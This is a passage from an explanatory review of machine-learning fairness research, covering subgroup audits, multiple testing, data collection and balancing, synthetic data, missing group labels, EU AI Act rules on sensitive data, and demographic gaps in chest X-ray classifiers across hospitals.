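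Holstege and colleagues looked for groups without using data on migration background. Their software starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly takes the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most and splits it into two clusters of similar students, until further splits would make the clusters too small. It found three clusters among 214,599 students from 2014. The researchers then used figures from the national statistics office to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

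| Cluster | Share of students | Classed as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: university students, mostly living far from home | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 2: mainly students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| 3: more vocational students, living closer to home | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The 2019 data gave a similar result. The software found two clusters. In the first, 46% of students were classed as high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the second, the figures were 17% and an estimated 14%.

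However, the search sorted students by the same three inputs that largely determined their scores, so large differences in risk between the clusters were almost inevitable. Anyone who read the scoring rules could have seen that they gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents. The evidence of indirect discrimination came from the comparison with statistics on migration background. Many auditors will not have those statistics and will be able to use the clusters only to decide which students to ask about.

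The audit also compared how often students were classed as high risk, not how often the classification was wrong. DUO had established the truth only for the 3,179 students whose cases its staff had reviewed. The clusters therefore do not show whether false accusations were more common among students with a non-European background.

### False discoveries and fresh data

An algorithm that searches for failing groups will usually find some, even if the classifier treats everyone alike. Holstege and colleagues showed this with artificial data for 1,000 people in which the true error measure was the same for everyone. Their clustering method still found substantial differences between clusters on the data it had searched, but these disappeared on data it had not searched.

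Testing more groups produces more false positives. Suppose an auditor has 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient and examines every group that one fact or a pair of facts can define. That gives 40 + 760 = 800 groups. At the 5% level, about 40 of them will appear to differ significantly from everyone else even if the classifier has no real gaps.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 800 groups, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00006, and the audit may miss real gaps in small groups. Splitting the data first is often better. The auditor searches one part freely, picks the three most worrying groups, and tests only those three on the other part, with a threshold of 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. The drawback is that each part contains fewer members of a small group. Holstege and colleagues reserved 20% of the Dutch data for testing. In that part,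 49% of students in the third cluster were classed as high risk, compared with 14% of other students.

Even on fresh data, a test can mislead if it tests the wrong hypothesis. In another simulation, Holstege and colleagues trained a classifier on labels that were unrelated to the inputs. Its predictions still differed between clusters, because any prediction calculated from the inputs will vary with them. A standard test often found these differences significant. They therefore also used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times to measure how large the differences become when labels and inputs are unrelated. Only a larger difference counts as evidence of bias. Whether this is the right standard depends on the purpose of the audit. A person singled out for investigation by a meaningless score may have good reason to object, even if the pattern arose by chance.

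A random split also can't show that a group will fail elsewhere, because both parts come from the same archive and share its peculiarities, such as a particular scanner or the hospital's habits in placing drains. Only an external test, on data from a different source, can show that.

For either kind of check, an auditor must be able to tell which new cases belong to the group. The clustering software used in the Dutch audit can do this by assigning each new student to the cluster with the most similar centre. OODSelect instead produces a list of existing examples, and Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed their subsets on new models but not on new examples. To confirm such a subset in its own patients, a hospital would first have to find a description that fits the subset, such as "patients with a support device", and then measure the classifier's errors on new patients who match that description.

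## Experiments on collecting more data or more balanced data

Developers often respond to a confirmed gap by collecting more data. New examples add information that reweighting cannot, but they reduce only some kinds of error and can introduce new spurious correlations.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available inputs. Bias, which here has nothing to do with prejudice, is the extra error that arises because the chosen type of model typically departs from that rule, for example because it can only draw straight boundaries. Variance is the error that arises because the model's answers depend on which examples happened to be in the training data. For each group,

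error = noise + bias + variance

and the gap between two groups is the difference in noise, plus the difference in bias, plus the difference in variance. (Where the model's typical answer is wrong, variation sometimes corrects it, so variance then counts as negative.)

Collecting more examples reduces variance but not noise, because two patients with identical recorded inputs remain indistinguishable however many patients the dataset contains. Reducing noise requires measuring something new about each case, such as a second X-ray view. This does not fix a shortage of examples, and the extra inputs can increase variance.

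A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues fit a separate curve for each group, of the form

error = δ + α / n^β

where n is the number of training examples from the group and δ is the floor that the error approaches. The floor consists of noise and any bias that more data would not remove. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5 for both groups, with floors of 8% for group A and 12% for group B:

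| Training data | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from A, 400 from B | 9% | 17% | 8 points |
| Four times as much from both groups | 8.5% | 14.5% | 6 points |
| 10,000 from each group | 9% | 13% | 4 points |
| Original data, with a new input that lowers B's floor to 8% | 9% | 13% | 4 points |
| 10,000 from each group, with the new input | 9% | 9% | 0 |

More examples or a better input alone halves the error gap between the groups, and closing it takes both. Extra data can also widen a gap. With 400 examples from group A and 10,000 from group B, both groups would have an error of 13%. Raising A to 10,000 examples would lower its error to 9% while B's stayed at 13%, which would create a gap of 4 points without making either group worse off.

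Chen and colleagues estimated such curves by training on random subsets of increasing size. On the Adult income dataset, the gap in false negative rates between women and men shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves suggested that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. These estimates are uncertain because the part of the error that is still falling at realistic sample sizes tends to obscure the part that would remain.

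The next step is to find where better inputs might help. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the women who earned over $50,000 and 16% of the men who did. In all other jobs, it missed 54% of these women and 46% of these men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the inputs may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could reduce the gap.

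The split assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training data, so it doesn't show what will happen if a spurious feature becomes less reliable. Even without such a change, more data of the same kind may do little for a minority group, as in the two-feature model. The developer has to change the proportions of the groups. In the archive of 1,000 chest films, adding 400 films of sick patients without a drain and 400 of well patients with one would make all four groups the same size. The drain would then carry no information about the disease, and unlike subsampling, this method would discard no films.

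### Dividing a collection budget

A group can also benefit from other groups' data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore model a group's error with two sample sizes, the group's own (n_g) and the total (n):

error in group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group's own data, and the second covers what it can learn from any group's data. For example, if income rises with education at the same rate in two groups but starts at different levels, data from both groups help estimate the slope, but each group's starting level can be estimated only from its own data.

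Suppose a developer can afford a fixed number of examples and wants the lowest average error in the population. If group g makes up a share γ_g of the population, one more example from it reduces the average error by about

γ_g × p × σ_g² / n_g^(p+1)

The budget is best spent when this gain is the same for every group. Otherwise, moving some of the budget to a group with a larger gain would improve the result. Each group's share of the training data should therefore be proportional to (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). The other two terms do not affect these shares because they do not depend on how the budget is divided.

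A developer who cares only about average accuracy should still over-represent the minority, because its first few examples are so informative. For two groups that make up 10% and 90% of the population, with equal σ and p = 0.5, the smaller group should supply about 19% of the training data, or about 37% if its σ² is four times as large as the other group's. A developer who wants to minimise the error of the worst-off group would generally choose a different split.

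The relative importance of a group's own sample size and the total sample size varied across the five datasets that Rolf and colleagues studied. In a task with images of animals and vehicles, each group's error depended almost entirely on its own sample size. For skin lesions, adding images of patients under 55 did little to improve accuracy on older patients, but accuracy on younger patients did improve with a larger total. In the three datasets of text or tables, the total mattered more. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) proposes predicting how much balance will matter from how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation, but warns that noisy group labels and small samples can distort the prediction.

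Rolf and colleagues also found that average error often changed little over a wide range of allocations, while the errors of individual groups changed considerably. Changing the allocation can therefore often help the worst-off group without raising average error much. Reweighting and group DRO helped most when one group was very scarce in the training data, and their advantage shrank as the allocation improved. Reweighting is a poor substitute for collecting more data partly because it increases random error. One hundred examples with a weight of 10 count as much in total as 1,000 examples with a weight of 1, but the random error in the group's estimated loss is about three times as large.

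A small pilot sample can guide how much data to collect from each group, though not very precisely. Rolf and colleagues drew 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted the error formula, and used it to choose the mix for a larger sample. Averaged over ten trials, this mix gave a lower worst-group error than sampling the genres equally or in proportion to the population, without raising the average error. But when the new sample was eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

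### When more data make a classifier worse

In their skin-lesion data, Rolf and colleagues found an exception to the error formula's assumption that a larger training set never hurts performance. One source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving out that source raised AUROC on images from the other sources from 0.890 to 0.905.

One explanation is that combining sources can make the source itself a spurious feature. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined this in four public chest X-ray collections. Fluid around the lung appeared in 40% of images from CheXpert and 6% of those from PadChest. When the two are combined, the odds of fluid are therefore more than ten times as high for a CheXpert image as for a PadChest image. Within either collection, the source doesn't help predict fluid because it is the same for every image.

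A network can exploit this only if it can recognise an image's source, which was very easy. A network shown only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of each image could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded the source, even for collections they had not been trained on.

Compton and colleagues trained models on one collection and then on two, for nine labels and every ordered pair of collections. They tested each model on both collections, with four groups defined by source and disease. Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though half of the test data came from the same source as the added data. When they held training set size constant, adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons.

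In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where the source points to the right answer and fell in the others, as one would expect if the network used the source as a shortcut. Some of the losses may have a simpler explanation, which is that adding a collection with little disease tends to lower a model's scores for everyone, so at an unchanged cut-off the model misses more sick patients at both hospitals. Losses did tend to be larger when the disease was rarer in the added collection. A second collection nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but rarely with pneumonia, which was harder to detect.

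Compton and colleagues then balanced the pairs by dropping healthy patients from the collection with less disease until the disease was equally common in both. In the 47 cases where adding data had hurt, balancing improved results 45 times, but the balanced pair beat a single collection in only 33 of those 45. In the 61 cases where adding data had helped, balancing made results worse 26 times, probably because it discarded data. Across all comparisons, balancing reduced the share in which two collections did worse than one from 43% to 27%.

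Balancing can also fail because it removes only the direct link between source and disease. Suppose both disease and an older scanner make a film whiter. In a balanced dataset, the scanner alone does not predict disease, but whiteness is weaker evidence of disease on films from the older scanner. A classifier can therefore still benefit from clues about the scanner, and errors in those clues can affect its predictions.

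Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found similarly mixed results with patient records instead of images. They predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 training records from each. Adding one hospital's records to the training data of two others raised AUROC by 0.08 at the first and lowered it by 0.01 at the second.

To choose which data to add, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, and treated the hospitals as more different the more confidently it did so. At one hospital, a model trained on local records alone had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The measure is only a rough guide, since its correlation with the change in performance between pairs of hospitals was −0.30. Differences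 in the hospitals' mix of age, sex and race did not significantly predict performance, so picking partner hospitals because their patients look demographically similar may help little.

Worst-group accuracy also did not always rise with AUROC. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it from 58% to 83% at one hospital and lowered it from 75% to 50% at the hospital where AUROC had improved. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small samples, and the gain could be partly due to chance for the same reason.

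### What balancing men and women leaves out

Balancing a dataset by sex can leave a classifier just as dependent on features correlated with sex. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using two collections of photographs of people, COCO (labelled with objects) and imSitu (labelled with activities). They balanced each collection by dropping images until every label appeared equally often with men and women.

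The researchers then trained a second network, the attacker, to guess a person's gender from the first network's outputs. For comparison, they had another attacker guess from the true labels, with random errors added to match the first network's accuracy. If the first attacker does better, the first network's outputs reveal more about gender than the task requires.

| Dataset | Training images | Correct guesses from network outputs | Correct guesses from labels with random errors | Excess |
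|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points |

Balancing made gender somewhat harder to guess from the outputs, but the excess stayed about the same. The size of the excess is hard to interpret because the first attacker saw the network's detailed scores, while the second saw only yes-or-no labels, which contain less information. This difference does not explain why balancing failed to reduce the excess. The experiment also measured how much the outputs reveal about gender, which is different from a gap in error rates.

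Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in features nobody had labelled, and give the example of children in photographs of people cooking. Numbers make the mechanism clearer. Suppose a dataset contains 500 cooking and 500 other photographs of each sex, so gender and cooking are unrelated. Children appear in the following shares of the photographs:

| | Cooking | Not cooking |
|---|---|---|
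| Women | 60% | 40% |
| Men | 30% | 10% |

Children appear in 45% of the cooking photographs and 25% of the others, so a network that labels every photograph containing a child as "cooking" is right 60% of the time. It correctly labels 60% of the women who are cooking but only 30% of the men who are. It also wrongly labels 40% of the women who are not cooking, compared with 10% of the men who are not. The gap between women and men is 30 points on both measures, even though the dataset is perfectly balanced.

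The developer could balance children as well, but other unlabelled features would remain, such as aprons or the type of kitchen. Balancing ten yes-or-no features together with a yes-or-no label requires 2,048 equal cells, many of which would be empty in a real collection. Somebody would also have to think of the features first. Wang and colleagues instead trained the network so that gender became hard to predict from its internal features. This reduced the excess by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

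### Synthetic minority examples

Image generators offer a way to fill the rare cells without finding real cases. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, do this without group labels:

1. Divide the images in each class into clusters that look alike.
2. Adapt an existing image generator, Stable Diffusion, to produce images of each cluster.
3. Generate as many images as the original dataset contains, most of them from rare clusters, and train a classifier on both sets.
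4. Refit the classifier's last layer on a smaller synthetic set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters.

Worst-group accuracy reached 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. The first two are only about 3 points below last-layer retraining on real images with group labels. The method depends on the spurious feature being visible enough to shape the clusters. Luo and colleagues note that some rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting instead.

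The generator also brings in outside information. Stable Diffusion had learned from a vast number of images what birds and backgrounds look like, but it may have learned much less about a rare disease in an under-represented group of patients. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) notes that collecting real examples from such groups can be impractical, but warns that synthetic data can introduce its own biases. A hospital should therefore test the resulting classifier on real patients from the group.

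Results on tables of personal data are less encouraging so far. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026), synthetic records raised accuracy for non-white people in a law-school dataset from 75.5% to 77.7%. A baseline labelled OS, presumably oversampling, also reached 77.7%. Both figures come from a single run.

### Selecting less data

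A small subset of a dataset might serve minority groups better than the whole if the mix of examples matters more than their number. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) select such a subset without group labels. They first train a network with increasing weight on the examples it finds easy, which pushes it towards the spurious feature. Examples that remain hard for this network probably belong to minority groups, so they select these first. They then train a second network to learn what the first one missed, and use it to measure how hard the core features are in each image. They fill the rest of the subset with majority examples that cover a range of difficulty.

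The next table compares worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, after ordinary training with balanced class weights. Waterbirds has 240 minority images in all, and its 10% samples contain about 480 images each.

| Training data | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Selected 10% | 91.9% | 79.4% | 84.3% |
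| Random 10%, balanced with group labels | 92.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |

Discarding 90% of the images at random was harmful on all three datasets, so the improvement came from the choice of images. On Waterbirds, it also lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%. The method does not make collection cheaper, because somebody has to gather and label the full dataset first. It also cannot select minority cases that the original dataset lacks, so those still have to be collected.

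### Missing, wrong and inferred group labels

Developers can target data collection at particular groups only if they know who belongs to each group, and organisations often don't have this information. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 records from a public employment service in Barcelona and found that gender was missing from 24.0% and country of origin from 14.5%.

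With that much information missing, the data may not show even which group has the higher rate. For example, imagine that 1,000 people apply for jobs and 240 have no recorded gender. Among the rest, 38 of 380 women (10%) and 46 of 380 men (12%) are shortlisted. Half of the 240 others are women, and 24 of the 240 are shortlisted. If all 24 are men, the true rates are 7.6% for women and 14.0% for men. If all 24 are women, the rates are 12.4% for women and 9.2% for men. Many analyses leave out the incomplete records, which amounts to assuming that neither case is true.

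Wrong labels tend to make a gap look smaller. If two groups are equal in size and a share e of the labels is wrong at random,

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

so with 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 12 points appears as 9.6, and with 25% wrong it appears as 6. Errors that are not random can distort the result in either direction.

This is a particular concern when someone infers the attribute, for example from a name or a photograph. The gender labels in Wang and colleagues' COCO experiment came from image captions, so they record what the caption writers assumed about the people pictured, and they allowed only two genders. The Barcelona records included a few non-binary candidates, and software that guesses "man" or "woman" would have misclassified all of them. Inference also creates a record about a trait that the person may have chosen not to disclose.

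Asking people directly gives better labels but has drawbacks for them. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can subject the groups it is meant to help to extra surveillance, or bypass their consent. They add that more data will not solve the problem if the labels misrepresent a group. A developer can limit the intrusion by asking for group labels only where they are most useful. A few hundred labelled cases may be enough to measure a large gap or to refit a last layer. Official statistics can sometimes replace individual records, as in the Dutch student-grant audit.

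### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and some other traits. Sex and age are not among them, so a company can usually measure a gap between women and men under the ordinary rules for personal data, but it needs a specific legal basis to measure a gap between ethnic groups.

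The EU AI Act of 2024 provides one in Article 10(5). Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, may exceptionally process specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original text sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, including pseudonyms.
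- Only authorised people have access.
- Nobody passes the data on to other parties.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

The first condition gives the experiments on synthetic data some legal relevance, because a provider has to explain why synthetic data would not be enough. The need to measure errors on real people is a strong reason. The permission does not oblige anyone to disclose their ethnicity, so missing labels will remain a problem.

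In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing this rule as part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments. Its draft would have extended the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and relaxed the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Parliament approved the omnibus in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval later that month. The adopted law may differ from the Commission's draft, so before collecting sensitive data, a developer should check in the published regulation which systems the permission covers and how strict the necessity test is.

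Galdón-Clavell notes that the omnibus also postponed the compliance deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought the EU time. The delay also gives providers time to collect the group labels they will need to find a gap between groups and check whether new data have closed it.

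## Medical imaging studies across hospitals

Even if a developer closes a performance gap between groups on data from the training source, the gap may reappear at another hospital. Chest X-rays are well suited to studying this problem because hospitals in several countries have published large collections of them.

### Hospital markers, race and missed diagnoses

In 2018 Zech and colleagues found that a network for detecting pneumonia could use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut. The same problem can arise when developers pool X-ray collections. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) mentions one possible clue to the hospital, the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the film.

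In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray classifiers underdiagnosed Black patients, meaning they were more likely to label sick patients in this group as healthy. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.99, even with low-quality images. These results raised the question of whether disease classifiers use race as a shortcut, and whether a fix that stops them at one hospital also works at another.

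### A test with 3,456 models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, investigated both questions with six public datasets, which differ greatly in how common each disease is:

| Dataset | Location | Images | Pneumothorax | No abnormal finding | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 3.4% | 39.8% | Yes |
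| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 8.7% | 10.0% | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 4.7% | 53.8% | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 28.4% | – | No |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 0.3% | 34.9% | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 0.7% | 41.2% | No |

They trained most of their networks on MIMIC-CXR and used the other five datasets for external tests. Each network had one of four tasks: detecting fluid around the lung, a pneumothorax or an enlarged heart, or recognising films with no abnormal finding. They defined the groups in four ways, by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. Combining the four tasks and four groupings with six training algorithms, 12 combinations of settings and three random seeds gave 3,456 models.

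The algorithms included ordinary training, resampling, group DRO, two forms of adversarial training, and a method that averages a network's parameters over the course of training. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict a patient's group from the classifier's internal features, and the classifier learns features that make this prediction fail.

Yang and colleagues compared the rates of errors that leave a sick patient undiagnosed. They used the false negative rate for the three diseases and the false positive rate for "no finding", where a false positive means the network called a sick patient's film clear.

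With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over reached 30 percentage points on MIMIC-CXR. In a smaller test with photographs of the eye, the gap in missed retinopathy between younger and older patients was 43 points, while gaps on skin images were below 2 points. Differences in disease prevalence between groups explained only part of the gaps, because significant gaps remained when the researchers tested the X-ray models on a set with equal prevalence in every group.

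Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was predicting "no finding", 0.71 for race when it was detecting fluid around the lung, and 0.59 for sex when it was detecting pneumothorax. These correlations do not prove that the encoding caused the gaps, but shortcut testing gives firmer evidence of cause.

### Closing the gap at the training hospital

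Several methods worked well on new films from the training source. Ordinary networks for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in false negative rates between the youngest and oldest adults. Resampling narrowed gaps in some cases, and group DRO and adversarial training could close the age gap with little change in overall AUROC.

The repair made the models worse in ways that AUROC does not measure. On the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Some conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration is unavoidable when groups differ in prevalence, and it matters most if doctors see the score itself. Models with smaller gaps in error rates also had lower average precision (a summary of the share of flags that are correct at different cut-offs).

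This is roughly what one would expect if the methods partly worked by moving all of one group's scores up or down.

### What happened at other hospitals

For every combination of task and attribute, models with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUROC in the external tests. The size of the group gap was much less predictable than AUROC. In 5 of the 16 combinations, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps on the external data. In 3 others, the correlation between gaps on MIMIC-CXR and gaps on the external data was positive but below 0.5.

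The correlation between the local and external gaps varied widely. For fluid around the lung and age, it was 0.98, so a developer could safely have chosen the model with the smallest local gap. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, and that choice would have tended to widen the external gap. The correlation was at least 0.5 in half of the pairings of condition and demographic attribute, so the results are more mixed than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that local fairness does not transfer. The results for race are less certain than those for age and sex because CheXpert is the only external dataset that records race.

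To analyse how a gap changes between hospitals, they split it into parts. For women and men,

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate

One network was trained on CheXpert for the "no finding" task. On new CheXpert films, its false positive rate was 0.1 percentage points lower for women than for men, a difference that was not significant. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women, having risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. (The published changes imply a gap of 3.0 points, slightly less than the reported 3.2.) A fairness method applied at the hospital that supplied CheXpert would have had almost no gap to correct.

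The formula shows which group's errors changed but not why. Women at the two hospitals may have had different illnesses, or the hospitals may have recorded illnesses differently. The cut-off could also have contributed, because Yang and colleagues set it separately for each dataset by maximising the F1 score, which depends on how common the label is. In CheXpert, 10% of films have no finding, compared with 40% in MIMIC-CXR. Choosing the cut-off this way usually means more films are classified as clear where clear films are common. If a larger share of sick women than sick men have borderline scores, this will raise the women's error rate more.

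### Choosing a model without data from the next hospital

A developer often has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the training source. They excluded models whose AUROC was too far below that of the best ordinary model. They then compared the chosen model's gap with the smallest gap of any model not excluded, as measured on the external data, for 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute.

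Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap. DANN, one of the adversarial methods, had the smallest average external gaps of the six algorithms.

A simple example suggests a reason. Suppose women at hospital A have their X-rays earlier in an illness, when the signs are fainter, so a network misses 15% of sick women and 10% of sick men. The network can learn to close this gap during training by recognising women and raising their scores. At hospital B, women and men have X-rays at the same stage of illness. The network still raises women's scores, so it misses perhaps 6% of sick women and 10% of sick men, and gives more false alarms for healthy women. A network that could not recognise sex would have a 5-point gap at hospital A and none at hospital B.

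Chance may be another reason. The MIMIC-CXR test set had 8,279 films from Black patients, and at the dataset's overall rate of 3.4%, only about 280 of them would show a pneumothorax. A false negative rate of 30% measured on 280 films has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The model with the smallest measured gap may therefore rank first partly by chance. A probe for race uses all the films, not just those showing a pneumothorax, so its result is more stable.

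The evidence for the rule is weaker than the published p-values make it look. One p-value is below 10⁻⁹³, but the test appears to compare 1,000 random redraws of the results for each rule. More redraws would make the p-value smaller without adding patients. Sixteen of the 42 combinations also come from a single dataset, CheXpert. The rule did better on average, but that does not guarantee a smaller gap at any particular hospital.

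Removing information about an attribute can also be the wrong aim, because some attributes, such as sex, can be legitimate predictors. Yang and colleagues say that in such cases a model should rely on the attribute as much as its true effect justifies. They regard race as a less direct influence on the diseases they studied, one that may act through income or living conditions. That link can vary between places and over time, so an adjustment for race learned at one hospital may not suit another.

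All of this evidence is retrospective, and the study did not follow what happened to patients. Software extracted many of the disease labels, including those in MIMIC-CXR and NIH, from radiologists' written reports. Errors in these labels can distort the measured gaps, and a difference in labelling between hospitals can look like a failure of fairness to transfer. Yang and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's results for each group after a hospital starts using it. They noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of medical AI.

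### Distorting the images

Wang and colleagues tried to hide patients' attributes without the group labels that adversarial training needs, by randomly distorting every training image. They rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect. They expected this to make race, age and sex harder for a network to detect and therefore less useful as shortcuts.

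Distorting the images hid race much better than sex. Networks trained to identify race had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.95 with the original images and 0.71 to 0.83 with the distorted ones. For sex, AUROC fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. The next table shows the gaps in detection, averaged over ten chest X-ray findings.

| Groups compared by | Error-rate gap, original images | Error-rate gap, distorted images | AUROC gap, original images | AUROC gap, distorted images |
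|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.5 points | 5.2 points | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Age | 20.8 points | 17.9 points | 0.114 | 0.125 |
| Sex | 2.7 points | 2.1 points | 0.010 | 0.014 |

The reductions in error-rate gaps in the paper's summary (5%, 14% and 22%) are relative. The absolute reductions are 0.3, 2.9 and 0.6 percentage points, and the intervals before and after overlap almost completely. The AUROC gaps for age and sex increased. The method also slightly reduced average AUROC for the ten findings, from 0.744 to 0.724.

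Wang and colleagues also tried distorting images only after the network was trained. They made 12 distorted copies of each film and averaged the network's predictions. This reduced the gap in error rate between age groups to 18.1 points without retraining, so it could help a hospital that has bought a classifier and can't change it. But it widened the racial gap in precision from 4.4 to 6.0 points.

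Training on distorted images reduced the error-rate gap between age groups from 27.3 to 12.8 points in a test set of only 243 brain scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, the distortions again reduced how much demographic information the network's features contained. This is encouraging if weaker encoding helps at new hospitals, but it doesn't measure the error-rate gap.

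### Medical foundation models

Since 2025, much of the research has moved to medical foundation models, which are large networks that learn general features from many images and that developers can then adapt to particular diseases. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on MIMIC-CXR films and their reports. On 666 CheXpert films, it detected three findings about as well as radiologists or better, but its rate of missed diagnoses varied more between demographic groups than theirs did.

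CheXzero also encoded patients' race. A probe of its features identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while three radiologists who tried to guess race from 480 films did only slightly better than chance.

The study supports the earlier finding that a comparison at one hospital may not hold at others. CheXzero and a conventional network trained with disease labels had almost the same AUROC for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR (0.85 and 0.84). CheXzero consistently had smaller gaps there, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on the four external datasets. A developer who tested only on MIMIC-CXR would have chosen the model that was usually less fair elsewhere. Yuzhe Yang led both this study and the one from 2024, so the two are not fully independent.

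Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found no consistent link between how strongly race was encoded and the size of subgroup performance gaps. They kept a foundation model called Rad-DINO fixed and trained small add-on networks to detect eight findings, using features from different combinations of its 12 layers. The add-ons that used only early layers encoded race most weakly, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for those that used only late layers. Yet some of the largest gaps occurred with the early layers, and others with a combination spread evenly over the network, which encoded race strongly.

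This contradicts a general rule that weaker encoding means smaller gaps, but it does not refute the 2024 result. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC instead of error rates, used one dataset and did no external test. Race was also easy to predict from all four layer combinations, so the experiment didn't test models that contain little information about race. They advise measuring the gap directly for each task, which a developer with suitable data should do whichever result holds more widely.

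Other foundation models also have their largest gaps by age. The chest X-ray models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* had clear gaps by age and smaller ones by sex and race, though results for Asian patients often differed considerably from the average in either direction. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compared two retinal models, one trained on 904,170 photographs from a London hospital and the other on the same number from Shanghai. Both did well on data unlike their training data, but they had gaps between age groups, while sex and ethnicity made little difference. As with the acne classifier, these age gaps may have causes other than a shortcut.

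### Pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from stained tissue, and staining varies between laboratories. A network can recognise the hospital from the stain, and if hospitals serve different populations, the stain also correlates with race. Wang and colleagues cite a breast-cancer model that inferred patients' ethnicity from the staining at one site, which had more Black patients than the others.

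This problem persists in foundation models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that most of the ten models it examined grouped slides more clearly by hospital than by biological class. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* found such weaknesses in all 20 models it tested and warns that they can cause major diagnostic errors. Corrections reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

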